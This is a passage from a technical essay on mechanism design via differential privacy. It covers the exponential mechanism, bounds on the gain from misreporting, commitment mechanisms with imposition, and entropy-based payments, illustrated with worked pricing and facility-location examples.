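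(2Δ/ε) · ln(|S|/ρ).

This bound doesn't depend on the population size n. With Δ = 1, ε = 0.1, a hundred alternatives and a 1% chance of failure, it is 20 · ln(10,000), or about 184, which is 0.18 per agent among 1,000 agents and 0.0018 among 100,000. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so doubling the number of alternatives adds only about 14.

Because adding alternatives raises the bound on the mechanism's shortfall only slightly, a seller loses very little by choosing from a finite set of prices. Roth uses the prices α, 2α and so on up to 1. Rounding the ideal price down to the nearest of these loses at most α per buyer, and everyone who would have bought at the ideal price still buys. With α = 1/n, rounding loses the seller at most one unit in total, and for 1,000 buyers the bound on the mechanism's own shortfall rises only from 184 to 230.

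The definition of β-implementation asks for the expected value, which takes one more step. If the value per agent lies between 0 and 1, a failure costs at most n, so the expected loss is at most (2Δ/ε) · ln(|S|/ρ) + ρn. Choosing ρ = 2Δ/(εn), for populations large enough that this is below 1, gives

expected loss ≤ (2Δ/ε) · (ln(εn|S| / 2Δ) + 1).

Divided by n, this goes to 0 as the population grows.

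### The two prices with 1,000 buyers

Let 600 of 1,000 buyers have the high value of 1.2, and let ε = 0.1. If everyone reports honestly, a price of 1 earns 600 and a price of 0.5 earns 500. The exponents are 0.1 · 600/2 = 30 and 0.1 · 500/2 = 25, so the odds in favour of price 1 are e^5, about 148 to 1. The seller posts the lower price about 0.67% of the time and loses 0.67 units of revenue on average. The general bound is looser, since it allows a loss of 100 with probability 2e^(−5), about 1.3%.

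If one high buyer reports low, the seller's expected revenue from price 1 drops to 599, and the odds against the low price fall by a factor of e^0.05 to about 141 to 1. This factor is well within what privacy allows because the lie changes the apparent revenue at only one of the two prices. The chance of the low price rises from 0.669% to 0.703%. The low price is worth an extra 0.5 to this buyer, so the buyer gains 0.00017 in expectation by lying.

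A buyer has the most to gain from lying when the two prices would bring in nearly the same revenue. With 501 high buyers, a seller who treats the reports as true posts a price of 1, but a lie by one high buyer makes the two prices tie. Under the exponential mechanism, the same lie raises the chance of the low price from 48.75% to 50%, an expected gain of 0.006 for that buyer.

### Coalitions and repeated use

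Truthful mechanisms often fail when agents lie together. Suppose a town uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism to decide whether to build a road that is worth 1 each to Ana and Ben and −10 to Carla. If all three report honestly, the town doesn't build it. If Ana and Ben both report 20, the town builds it and neither pays anything, because either report of 20 would outweigh Carla's −10 without the other.

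Differential privacy by itself limits what a coalition can gain by misreporting. If k agents change their reports, we can treat the changes as happening one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most e^(kε). Avigad (2008), in slides also titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, applies this bound to the sum of the members' utilities and notes that side payments then don't matter, because they only move money within the coalition. For small kε, *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) bounds each member's gain by 2kε.

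The protection weakens as the coalition grows. With ε = 0.1 and ten agents misreporting, the factor is e, and the general bound gives almost no guarantee. The actual gain can be much smaller than the bound allows. If ten of the 600 high buyers report low, the chance of the low price rises from 0.67% to 1.1%, and each of them gains about 0.002.

The parameters also add when the designer uses the same reports more than once. If two private mechanisms have parameters ε_1 and ε_2, the probability of any pair of outcomes changes by a factor of at most e^(ε_1 + ε_2), so together they are (ε_1 + ε_2)-differentially private. Ordinary truthfulness has no such property. A second-price auction is truthful on its own, but if the seller uses this week's bids to set next week's minimum price, bidders have a reason to bid low this week. With private mechanisms, a seller who uses ε = 0.1 every week for a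 year reaches a total of 5.2, at which the bound is useless. To keep the year's total at 0.1, ε must be about 0.002 a week, which makes the bound on each week's shortfall 52 times as large.

### Why near-indifference is a weak reason for honesty

The proof of near-indifference holds for any two reports, whether or not one of them is true. Nissim and colleagues conclude that every report is nearly dominant in a private mechanism, so truthful reporting has no special status. If buyers report at random, the exponential mechanism will choose a price that is nearly optimal for their reported values but not necessarily for their true ones.

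They also object that the theory offers no way to choose ε. For the two prices and 1,000 buyers, the trade-off looks like this:

| ε | Chance of the wrong price with 600 high buyers | Largest expected loss of revenue, for any number of high buyers | Largest gain from one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38% | 56 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.67% | 5.6 | 0.006 |
| 1 | practically 0 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Each tenfold rise in ε cuts the seller's worst-case loss to about a tenth and makes the possible gain from lying about ten times as large. To choose ε, the seller would have to know how large a gain buyers will ignore. Roth suggests letting ε shrink as the population grows. With ε = 1/√n, both the gain from lying and the seller's loss per buyer go to zero. That is reassuring for very large populations, but it doesn't help a seller with 1,000 buyers choose between ε = 0.01 and ε = 1.

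The most damaging objection is that lying can be strictly dominant. In the two-price example, every low report reduces the apparent revenue at price 1 and leaves the revenue at 0.5 unchanged, so it always raises the chance of the low price, which all buyers prefer. Reporting low is therefore strictly better for every buyer, whatever the others do. If all 1,000 buyers have high values and report low, the apparent revenues are 0 at price 1 and 500 at price 0.5. The odds in favour of 0.5 are then e^25, about 72 billion to 1, and the seller almost certainly earns 500 instead of 1,000.

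Any rule that uses the reports in the seller's interest, not just the exponential mechanism, will give buyers a reason to report low. That reason can be very weak. When the other 999 buyers report low, a high buyer who joins them gains less than a trillionth of a unit, and the slightest dislike of lying would outweigh that. But this lie is easy to find, and a buyer who doesn't mind lying has no reason to report high. The definition of ε-dominance doesn't determine which kind of buyer a seller will face.

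Pai and Roth, and Roth in the later lecture notes, give a partial reply in which the seller makes reports binding. After the exponential mechanism has picked a price, the seller supplies and charges everyone whose reported value is at least that price, and refuses everyone else. A high buyer who reported low now goes without the good if the price is 1. With 600 high buyers and ε = 0.1, a high buyer expects a surplus of 0.203 from reporting honestly and 0.005 from lying. Privacy still ensures that an honest buyer would gain little by influencing the price, and once the price is set, honesty is the best report. Honest reporting therefore remains nearly dominant, but many lies are no longer nearly dominant.

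Binding reports do even better in the example, making honesty strictly best even when everybody else lies. A high buyer gets 0.7 − 0.5P by being honest, where P is the chance of price 1 after an honest report, and 0.7 − 0.7P* by lying, where P* is the chance of that price after a lie. Honesty is better whenever P/P* is below 1.4, and privacy keeps the ratio at or below e^0.05, about 1.05.

Binding reports work here because a high buyer who is refused at price 1 loses 0.2. If the high value is 1.01 instead of 1.2, that buyer loses only 0.01, and by the same calculation honest reporting requires P/P* to be below 1.02. When few others report high, the ratio is close to 1.05, so the buyer again does better by reporting low. Binding reports therefore restore honesty only if a false report hurts the agent enough, compared with ε. Nissim and colleagues use this comparison in their own remedy, which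 adds an occasional lottery in which every false report leaves the agent worse off.

Payments can make honesty exactly dominant when the objective f is the sum of the agents' valuations. According to Pai and Roth, Huang and Kannan showed in 2012 that the exponential mechanism exactly maximises the expected value of f plus 2Δ/ε times the entropy of the lottery, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. The designer can therefore treat the entropy term as the valuation of one extra, imaginary agent and charge Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. This method does not work for a seller who wants to maximise revenue, because revenue is not a sum of valuations.

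A designer can use privacy to protect one group of people and a different method to get honest reports from another. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) studies a broker who wants to match a seller with a buyer and has a sample of earlier traders' valuations. The exponential mechanism uses the sample to pick a trading mechanism from a finite list. Every mechanism on the list is truthful, so the new traders gain nothing by misreporting their valuations. Privacy limits how much the choice reveals about each earlier pair and how much any one pair could have influenced it.

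A differentially private broker cannot guarantee close to the largest gains from trade for every distribution of valuations. Suppose that half of the pairs have a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value x, and the other half have a seller with value x and a buyer with value 1. A posted price of x lets every pair trade, and any other price loses half of the trades, but a list of prices fixed in advance may not contain x. If the distribution has no such spikes, a sample of about 1/α² + 1/(εα) pairs is enough to come within α of the largest gains from trade, apart from logarithmic factors. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, those terms are 10,000 and 1,000, so privacy increases the sample the broker needs by only about a tenth.

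### When each agent receives an outcome of its own

So far, the mechanism has chosen one alternative for everybody. In other problems each agent gets something separate, such as a route to work, and ordinary differential privacy is then too strict. Suppose there are plenty of red and blue bicycles, and each person wants one colour. If the mechanism is ε-differentially private, Ana's chance of getting a red bicycle can change by a factor of at most e^ε when Ana asks for red instead of blue. The mechanism therefore can't give Ana the requested colour with probability above e^ε/(1 + e^ε) in both cases. For ε = 0.1 that limit is 52.5%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

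*Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) proposed joint differential privacy. Under this condition, agent i's report may affect agent i's own outcome in any way, but it must have little effect on what the other agents receive. Formally, when agent i changes its report, the probability that the outcomes of the other n − 1 agents fall in any given set O changes by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Even if all the other agents pool their outcomes, they learn little about agent i's report.

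This condition makes honesty nearly dominant only if the mechanism also gives each agent something that is nearly best for the reported type, given what the others will do. Otherwise, a lie might still improve the liar's own outcome directly. Kearns and colleagues meet this requirement with a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator randomly draws a list of actions, one for each player, and privately tells each player theirs. No player can gain by doing something else if the others follow their advice.

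Advice of this kind can still be manipulated in a very large game. In one example, each of n people goes either to the beach or to the mountains, and p is the share who go to the beach. Beach types get 10p at the beach and 5(1 − p) in the mountains. Mountain types get 5p at the beach and 10(1 − p) in the mountains. One person's choice hardly affects anyone else. Everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountains, because a person who went to the other place alone would get almost nothing.

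Now suppose a mediator sends everyone to the beach if beach types are the minority, and to the mountains otherwise. This rule is odd, but a mediator may have any objective. With 500 beach types and 501 mountain types, everyone goes to the beach and the mountain types get 5 each. If one mountain type claims to be a beach type, everyone goes to the mountains and the liar gets 10. A single report can therefore change which equilibrium is chosen, even though the game is insensitive to any one person's action.

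The exponential mechanism would make this rule less sensitive to a single report. If it scores the beach by the number of reported mountain types and the mountains by the number of reported beach types, with ε = 0.1, the same lie raises the chance of the mountains by 2.5 percentage points and gains 0.125 instead of 5. Everybody does best by going to whichever place the mediator announces.

In a general game the players receive different advice, and the mediator has to compute the equilibrium privately. Kearns and colleagues do this by simulating repeated play. In each round, every simulated player shifts towards the actions that would have given it higher payoffs so far, and the mediator adds random noise to the payoffs so that the other players' behaviour does not reveal any one player's type. The average of this play is an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain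 more than a small amount α by ignoring the advice.

A player in their model can opt out but can't lie about its type, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Consider a player who opts out and takes some action *a*. If it instead opted in and took *a* regardless of the advice, the others would get nearly the same instructions, so by joint privacy its payoff would change by at most ε + δ. By the equilibrium property, following the advice is at most α worse than taking *a* regardless, so the player gains at most ε + δ + α by opting out. Pai and Roth give the corresponding bound for players who can also lie, 2ε + α. Both guarantees assume that the others take part honestly, so they establish an approximate equilibrium, not an approximately dominant strategy.

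Less noise gives a more accurate equilibrium but weaker privacy. When each player affects the others' payoffs by at most about 1/n, the error α is on the order of 1/(ε√n), where ε is the privacy parameter. With the best balance between accuracy and privacy, a player's possible gain from deviating is on the order of n^(−1/4), so reducing that gain to a tenth requires 10,000 times as many players.

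Chen, Egerstedt and Wang (2025), in *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization*, apply joint differential privacy to the charging of electric cars. They first show that when a schedule assumes honest reports, an owner who wants to charge after midnight can manipulate it by reporting too little household demand before midnight and too much after it. The algorithm then moves the other car's charging to before midnight, which lowers the price of electricity after midnight. Their remedy has no central mediator. Owners exchange updates only with their neighbours, add random noise to what they send, and take smaller steps as the calculation proceeds. The total gain from lying stays below a fixed limit however long the calculation runs, whereas earlier guarantees weakened with every round.

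The noise makes the schedule less accurate, which is the main criticism in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026). The paper considers agents with different data who fit a shared model. An agent can pull the model towards its own data by exaggerating its updates. When ten agents estimate a common average, one who doubles every update cuts its own long-run error by about 17% and raises the group's error. Chen and Wang use payments between neighbours instead of noise. These remove the motive to exaggerate over time, and the calculation still converges to the exact answer. Payments look like the better method where agents can pay one another, which leaves joint privacy for cases where they can't.

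### Large markets without added randomness

Economists had noticed long before that agents with little influence have little reason to lie. Roberts and Postlewaite analysed traders in large exchange economies in 1976. A trader who understates demand can push down the market price, but the effect shrinks as the number of traders grows. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* cites later results for such economies by Hammond in 1979, Champsaur and Laroque in 1982 and Jackson in 1992. Others found the same pattern in auctions with many buyers and sellers, and in procedures that match people to places. Nissim and colleagues point out that the results on auctions and exchange serve one objective, the sum of the agents' valuations, whereas the exponential mechanism accepts any objective with low sensitivity. They also note that lack of influence can do harm, citing Mailath and Postlewaite,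 who showed that when a large group must pay for a public good, people free-ride and the result is inefficient.

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) turned the idea into a test for mechanisms. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if honesty is best for an agent who takes the mechanism's "prices" as given, where a price can be any statistic that plays that role, such as a school's cut-off score. The test is weaker than truthfulness because honesty need only be approximately best in a large enough market, and only on average when the others' reports are drawn at random from a probability distribution, not for every list of reports they might send. Azevedo and Budish place the concept between approximate truthfulness for every list of reports and approximate Bayesian truthfulness, which considers only the one distribution that everybody expects.

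In the two-price example with 999 buyers, a simple rule takes the reports as true and posts the price with the higher revenue. Some lists of reports let a single high buyer gain 0.5 by lying, so the rule fails any test that, like differential privacy, covers every list. But a high buyer can change the price only if exactly 499 of the other 998 report high. If each reports high with probability one half, the chance is about 2.5%, and the expected gain is 0.013. If each reports high with probability 0.6, the chance is below one in ten billion. The expected gain vanishes as the market grows, so the rule passes the large-market test with no added randomness. Reporting low is still dominant, however, so a rule can pass the test without protecting the seller's revenue.

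## Making truthful reporting strictly best

Under the exponential mechanism, an agent can gain very little by lying. But nothing penalizes a lie, and in the two-price example every buyer does slightly better by reporting low. Because the gain is small, a small penalty for false reports is enough to make honesty best. Nissim and colleagues found a penalty that requires no money. The designer usually runs the exponential mechanism, but occasionally picks an alternative without looking at the reports and makes each agent act as if its report were true.

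### What agents do after the decision

In the standard model, an agent does nothing after reporting. In the model of Nissim and colleagues, each agent i also takes a reaction r_i after the designer announces the alternative s, and its utility u_i(t_i, s, r_i) depends on that reaction. For example, a buyer who sees the price decides whether to buy, and a family that learns where the new schools will be chooses one of them. An agent who is free to choose takes the reaction that is best for its true type. Imposition is the designer's power to make an agent take the reaction that is best for its reported type instead.

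One of their examples is a government that can afford two of three retraining programmes, say nursing, welding and coding. Each person grades the programmes 3, 2 and 1, and later attends whichever of the two open ones they prefer. If the government opens the two programmes with the highest total grades, and nursing and welding are competing for second place, a person who likes nursing best and welding second has a reason to grade welding 1 instead of 2.

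Under the proposed remedy, the government usually draws a pair of programmes, with better odds for pairs of higher total value, and lets each person choose between them. Occasionally it draws a pair purely at random and sends each person to whichever of the two they graded higher. If that pair is welding and coding, the person who marked welding down has to learn coding.

### The commitment mechanism

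The scheme occasionally uses the commitment mechanism. This mechanism draws an alternative s from a probability distribution that doesn't depend on the reports, and imposes on each agent the reaction that would be best at s if the reports were true.

A false report can't change which alternative comes up. It can only replace the agent's best reaction with another one, so lying never helps. Lying hurts when the alternative separates the agent's true type from the reported one, meaning that no reaction is best for both. For the seller, a price of 1 separates high buyers, who want to buy, from low buyers, who don't, but a price of 0.5 doesn't separate them because everyone buys.

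The size of the penalty depends on two numbers, one of which is the gap γ. Each possible lie costs the agent a different amount at different alternatives. The gap is the smallest, over all agents and all pairs of a true and a false type, of the most that a lie can cost. In the two-price example, a high buyer who reports low can't buy at a price of 1 and loses a surplus of 0.2. A low buyer who reports high has to pay 1 for something worth 0.7 and loses 0.3, so the gap is 0.2.

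The other number, p, is the smallest probability that the commitment mechanism gives to any separating alternative it uses. If it draws all alternatives with equal probability, p is 1/|S|. If it uses only some of the alternatives, γ must be the gap at those. Any lie lowers the agent's payoff by at least γ with probability at least p and never raises it, so it lowers the expected payoff by at least pγ.

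### The lottery and its proof

The full mechanism runs the exponential mechanism with probability 1 − q and the commitment mechanism with probability q. Suppose that each agent's best reaction depends only on its own type and on the alternative, which Nissim and colleagues call private reactions. Their theorem states that truthful reporting is then strictly dominant whenever

q · p · γ ≥ 2ε.

The proof compares the two parts. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so for ε up to 1 a lie gains less than 2ε under the exponential mechanism, whatever the others report. Under the commitment mechanism it loses at least pγ. The expected net gain from lying is therefore less than

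(1 − q) · 2ε − q · pγ ≤ (1 − q) · 2ε − 2ε = −2εq,

which is negative. The proof uses only the bound on the gain from lying, so any other mechanism with the same bound could take the exponential mechanism's place.

If an agent's best reaction also depends on what others know, as it does for the apartment owners who share a fire risk, truthful reporting is only an ex post Nash equilibrium. The commitment mechanism then has to work out the right reaction from everybody's reports, so a neighbour's false report can leave an honest owner without insurance they need. The designer must also publish the reports, so that owners who are free to choose can judge the risk for themselves.

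A more familiar way to reward honesty is to pick one agent at random and let that agent's report decide. But each agent is chosen with probability only 1/n, so the expected penalty for lying shrinks to about γ/n. For the penalty to exceed the gain from lying, ε would have to be less than γ/(2n), and the exponential mechanism would then be so close to a uniform draw that its accuracy bound would be useless. The commitment mechanism holds every agent to its report at the same time, so its penalty doesn't shrink as n grows.

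### Choosing ε and q

McSherry and Talwar gave no rule for choosing ε in their mechanism. Here the designer can calculate it, because a larger ε makes the exponential mechanism more accurate but also requires a larger q, the probability of using the commitment mechanism, which usually chooses outcomes poorly.

Suppose the value per agent lies between 0 and 1. The commitment mechanism then loses at most 1 per agent, which contributes at most q to the expected loss. The exponential mechanism loses at most (4Δ/nε) · ln(nε|S|/2Δ) per agent, a slightly looser form of the bound derived earlier. Take the smallest q that the theorem allows, 2ε/(pγ). Since q must be below 1, ε is below pγ, and we can replace ε by pγ inside the logarithm. Writing L for ln(npγ|S|/2Δ), the loss per agent is at most

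2ε/(pγ) + 4ΔL/(nε).

The first term rises with ε and the second falls. Nissim and colleagues set ε = sqrt(pγΔL/n), which makes the first term 2 · sqrt(ΔL/(pγn)) and the second twice as large. The total is

6 · sqrt(Δ/(pγn)) · sqrt(ln(npγ|S|/2Δ)).

For a large enough population, the mechanism therefore β-implements f with β equal to this expression. (The ε that minimises the sum is √2 times larger, but using it only lowers the 6 to about 5.7.) Apart from the logarithm, the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. If the gap is half as large, the designer needs about twice as many agents for the same guarantee.

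With ten alternatives, γ = 0.1, p = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the formula gives:

| Agents | ε | q | Bound on the loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00033 | 6.6% | 0.20 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.8% | 0.024 |

The loss here is at most 1 per agent under any mechanism, so the bound is useless for 10,000 agents. It first drops below 1 at about 26,000 agents. For a country of a million people, the bound is still 0.2, and the government would choose at random one time in fifteen.

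### The two prices again

The general theorem doesn't help the seller with 1,000 buyers. If the commitment mechanism posts each price half the time, then p = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the condition requires q · 0.1 ≥ 0.2, which is impossible because the probability q would have to be at least 2. If ε is chosen by the formula instead, the bound on the loss is 1.29 per buyer.

The seller can do much better by calculating what a buyer really gains from lying. At ε = 0.1 the largest gain from one lie, which the earlier table rounds to 0.006, is 0.00625, a thirty-second of the 0.2 that the general proof allows for. Under the commitment mechanism, the same lie costs 0.2 half of the time, or 0.1 on average. Honesty is strictly best for a high buyer if

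0.1q > 0.00625 · (1 − q),

that is, if q is above 0.059. Low buyers never had a reason to report high.

With q = 0.06, a seller whose 1,000 buyers are all high has a 94% chance of using the exponential mechanism, with expected revenue of 1,000, and a 6% chance of using the commitment mechanism, with expected revenue of 750. Overall expected revenue is 985, compared with about 500 under the exponential mechanism alone. A smaller ε improves the worst case further. With ε = 0.06 and q = 0.037, the expected loss stays below 10 units, or 0.01 per buyer, however many buyers are high.

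If the high value is 1.01 instead of 1.2, the gap is only 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the seller would then need q above 0.55, so it would post a random price more than half the time. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the required q to about 0.11 but makes the exponential mechanism less accurate.

### Why imposition alone is not enough

A designer who can hold agents to their reports, which is called imposition, may still need the exponential mechanism. Nissim and colleagues give an example in which imposition fails by itself. Suppose 1,000 buyers each value a good at either 0.001 or 1.2, and the seller can post a price of 0.001 or 1. The lower price earns at most 1 in total, so the seller posts 1 if even one buyer reports the high value. The seller also holds each buyer to the purchase decision that fits their report.

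Suppose that every buyer has the high value and reports the low one. The seller posts 0.001 and earns 1 instead of 1,000. A buyer who switches to the truth raises the price to 1, which cuts that buyer's surplus from 1.199 to 0.2. Nobody wants to switch, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to lie. Threatening to refuse a sale doesn't deter the lie, because a buyer who claimed a value of 0.001 is entitled to buy at 0.001. Adding a rare random price doesn't help much either, since it costs a liar 0.1 times its probability, while telling the truth costs the buyer 0.999.

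The exponential mechanism leaves buyers at most a small gain from lying. At ε = 0.1, one honest report raises the chance of the high price by at most 1.25 percentage points, which costs the buyer at most 0.0125. Running a commitment mechanism a little over 11% of the time then makes honesty strictly best, whatever the other buyers do.

It is also not always enough to run the exponential mechanism and make its reports binding, as Pai and Roth suggested for the seller. This deters a lie only if the exponential mechanism has a reasonable chance of picking an alternative at which the lie hurts the agent who told it. That chance may be close to zero when the alternatives that separate two types are bad for the objective. The commitment mechanism guarantees a minimum probability of picking such an alternative.

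### Objectives that one agent can swing

The construction needs an objective with low sensitivity, and a seller with a single painting doesn't have one. Nissim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding noise that depends on how sensitive the objective is at the reports actually received, but they leave this to future work. They also argue that an objective one agent can change substantially is fragile anyway, because a single garbled message could change its value just as much. That is a reason to be careful with such objectives, but it doesn't help the seller set a price.

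The requirement allows Δ to grow with the population as long as Δ/n goes to zero. In the insurance example, one owner's signal can change what all D owners in a building are willing to pay. The revenue from a given price can then change by as much as D sales, so Δ is D. The bound depends only on n/Δ, so a million owners in buildings of twenty apartments have the same guarantee as 50,000 independent buyers.

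### Types that no reaction separates

The commitment mechanism also requires agents to take a later action that it can restrict. When a town elects a mayor, citizens do nothing afterwards that a false ballot could spoil, so there is no penalty for lying and the construction fails. It also fails when two types always react alike. For example, buyers who value a good at 0.71 and 0.72 make the same purchases at prices of 0.5 and 1.

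A seller can treat buyers who bring in the same revenue at either price as one type. A designer who wants to know how strongly people feel can't do the same, because treating every citizen who has to live with the mayor as one type would leave no information.

Richer decisions make it easier to separate types. Nissim and colleagues consider a seller who sets a price for each of several digital goods, and buyers who have a value for every possible bundle. For any two types of buyer, some list of prices would lead them to buy different bundles, so the construction applies.

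Distinguishing between closer types raises the bound, though. If the seller's prices are multiples of 1/m and the types are just far enough apart for some price to fall between them, the gap is 1/m and a uniform draw gives p = 1/(m + 1). The bound is then roughly proportional to m. For a million buyers, it rises from 0.21 with price steps of 0.1 to 0.39 with steps of 0.05.

### Many alternatives: facilities on a street

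A uniform commitment mechanism gives each alternative a probability of 1/|S|, so the penalty for lying is very small when there are many alternatives. The problem of choosing sites for several facilities shows how to avoid this.

A town wants to place K facilities on a street of length 1 to minimise residents' average distance to the nearest one. Facilities and residents can be located only at multiples of 1/m. A resident's reaction is the choice of facility, so imposition means telling a resident which one to use. There are (m + 1)^K ways to place the facilities, and γ = 1/m. With m = 10 and K = 3, |S| is 1,331, and the bound for the uniform commitment mechanism drops below 1 only at about 6 million residents.

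Most of those 1,331 placements aren't needed to catch liars. Nissim and colleagues replace the uniform draw with one that uses only m placements. It picks a random pair of neighbouring points, j/m and (j + 1)/m, and puts one facility at the first and all the others at the second. Suppose a resident at 0.7 claims to live at 0.3. If the pair is 0.3 and 0.4, the mechanism sends this resident to 0.3, when 0.4 would have been closer. Some pair catches every possible lie in this way, so p is 1/m instead of 1/1,331. The bound becomes

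(6m/√n) · sqrt(ln(n(m + 1)^K / 2m²)),

in which the number of placements appears only inside the logarithm. It now drops below 1 at about 45,000 residents, and for a million it is 0.24.

Comparing the gain and loss from lies of the same size improves this bound. Nissim and colleagues show that a resident who misreports by a distance δ gains at most 2εδ from the exponential mechanism, because a small lie hardly changes the total distances. The tailored commitment mechanism sends the same resident to the wrong facility for mδ of the m pairs. The resident loses 1/m each time, so the expected loss is δ/m. Gain and loss are both proportional to δ, so q = 2εm is enough, whereas the general theorem requires 2εm². The bound for a million residents falls to about 0.08.

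A tailored commitment mechanism works when the logarithm of the number of alternatives is small compared with n, but some problems have too many alternatives. If an auctioneer sells n/2 identical items to n bidders, the number of possible sets of winners is close to 2^n, and its logarithm grows in proportion to n. The exponential mechanism's loss per agent then need not shrink as the population grows. Nissim and colleagues point to the same difficulty in matching problems, where each alternative is a complete list of who is matched with whom.

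### A street without a grid

If residents may live anywhere on the street, any fixed pair of sites leaves some small lies unpunished. Nissim and colleagues' commitment mechanism therefore draws a spacing at random from 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/2^M, where the designer sets M, and places two neighbouring sites that far apart at a random position. If a resident at 0.6 claims to live at 0.4, and the spacing is 1/16 with the left-hand site at 0.45, the mechanism sends this resident to 0.45 instead of the closer site at 0.5125.

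An agent who lies by δ now loses at least δ²/(8M) on average, because a small lie hurts the agent only when both the spacing and the position are right. The agent can gain as much as 2εδ. The loss is greater for large lies, but the gain may be greater for small ones, so the mechanism can't make exact honesty dominant. It does make honesty better than any report that is off by at least 2/2^M, and this distance is the r in the earlier guarantee for undominated strategies.

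The bound on the loss is 32 · sqrt(K + 1) · ln(n)/n^(1/3), so the loss vanishes as the population n grows. But for three facilities, the bound drops below 1 only at about 2.7 billion residents. The constants are generous and the true loss is surely smaller, but the theorem gives no usable number for a real town.

### Who has the power to impose?

Critics have questioned the premise of imposition most. Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015), in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, object that whether imposition is possible depends very much on the application. For example, a school authority can assign a child to a school, but a shop can't make a customer buy something.

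Nissim and colleagues reply that mechanism design already relies on imposition without calling it that. Auction designers assume the winner pays, and tax designers assume people can't opt out after they see the bill. Any mechanism that can leave participants worse off than if they had stayed away imposes at least participation. The reply is fair for payments people have agreed to in advance, but less convincing for reactions the designer would have to supervise, such as which clinic a patient visits.

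The designer also needs more power in some settings than in others. The seller with two prices only needs the power to refuse a sale, not to force one, because low buyers already dislike the effect of a high report on the price. If all agents report honestly, imposition restricts no one, because each agent already wants the reaction that fits their report.

Keeping the threat credible is harder. Suppose the commitment mechanism has posted a price of 1, and a customer who reported a value of 0.7 offers to pay it. The seller is supposed to refuse, but would lose a sale by doing so. If the seller accepts, the customer isn't penalized for the low report, and buyers who expect this will report low. The construction therefore depends heavily on the revelation principle's assumption that the designer does as promised.

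*A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) describes a weaker form of imposition, by Fotakis and Tzamos, that binds only agents whose reported location becomes a site. These agents must use the facility there, and everyone else goes to the nearest one. In *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, Jia (2026) proved that, for three facilities on a line, imposition is not needed to keep the total distance within a factor of 6 of the minimum.

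### Payments instead of imposition

Designers who can charge money but can't impose reactions can instead use the entropy result mentioned earlier, as long as the objective is the sum of the agents' valuations. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, prove that, among all lotteries ν over the alternatives, the exponential mechanism maximises

(expected total valuation under ν) + (2/ε) · H(ν),

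where H is the entropy, −Σ ν(s) ln ν(s). Valuations lie between 0 and 1, so Δ = 1.

The proof takes a few lines. Let w(s) be the total valuation of s and M(s) = exp(εw(s)/2)/Z the exponential mechanism's probability of picking it. Taking logarithms gives w(s) = (2/ε)(ln M(s) + ln Z). If we put this into the expression above, it becomes

(2/ε) · [ln Z − Σ ν(s) ln(ν(s)/M(s))].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ν and M, a measure of how much two lotteries differ. It is never negative and is zero only when ν = M. Huang and Kannan note that the same result is known in physics: a gas in equilibrium minimises its free energy, with 1/ε corresponding to temperature.

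The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments then work as usual, with the entropy term added to the others' expected valuation. Agent i's utility is the expression that the mechanism maximises, minus an amount that i can't affect, so i can't gain from a false report.

For example, suppose a town chooses between a park and a pool with ε = 1. One resident values the pool at 0.5 and the park at 0, and the other residents' valuations total 6 for the park and 5 for the pool. Reporting honestly raises the chance of the pool from 37.8% to 43.8% and requires a payment of 0.015, which gives the resident an expected utility of 0.204. Claiming a value of 1 would raise the chance to 50%, but the payment would rise to 0.062 and expected utility would be 0.188. Reporting 0 requires no payment and gives an expected utility of 0.189.

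A large number of alternatives weakens the guarantee only slightly, because there is no commitment mechanism to be diluted across them. Choosing three hospital sites out of fifty gives 19,600 alternatives. With ε = 0.1, the total shortfall is below 290 with probability 99%, or about 0.003 per resident in a town of 100,000. The imposing lottery with a uniform commitment mechanism would have no meaningful guarantee at that size.

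A designer who wants only honest reports and the largest total valuation doesn't need this mechanism, because the ordinary Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism provides both exactly. Huang and Kannan's version becomes that mechanism as ε grows without limit, and at smaller values of ε it adds privacy. They point out that Nissim and colleagues' construction gives up privacy. Its imposing lottery still chooses the alternative in a differentially private way, but the reaction the designer imposes on an agent depends directly on that agent's report.

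The payments can also compromise privacy, because a bill can reveal the valuation behind it. Huang and Kannan therefore add random noise to each payment. If only the payer sees the bill, the noise has a scale of 1/ε, or 10 when ε = 0.1, although the payments without noise never exceed 1. If all the bills are public and there are 1,000 agents, the scale is 10,000. The noise averages zero, so it doesn't affect an agent who cares only about expected money, but few people would accept such a bill. Even without noise, agents are guaranteed to come out ahead only on average. For example, the resident who wanted the pool pays 0.015 even if the town builds the park.

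### Checking a few reports

Some designers can neither charge money nor impose reactions. Fotakis and colleagues show that these designers can still make the exponential mechanism truthful for total valuation if they can check whether a report is true. In the earlier example, three residents live at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the town wants to minimise the longest journey, and the resident at 0.8 gains by claiming to live at 1. The town can check the addresses of the two outermost residents. It builds at the midpoint if both are correct, and otherwise removes any false report and starts again with the rest. The residents in between don't affect the midpoint, so the town doesn't need to check them.

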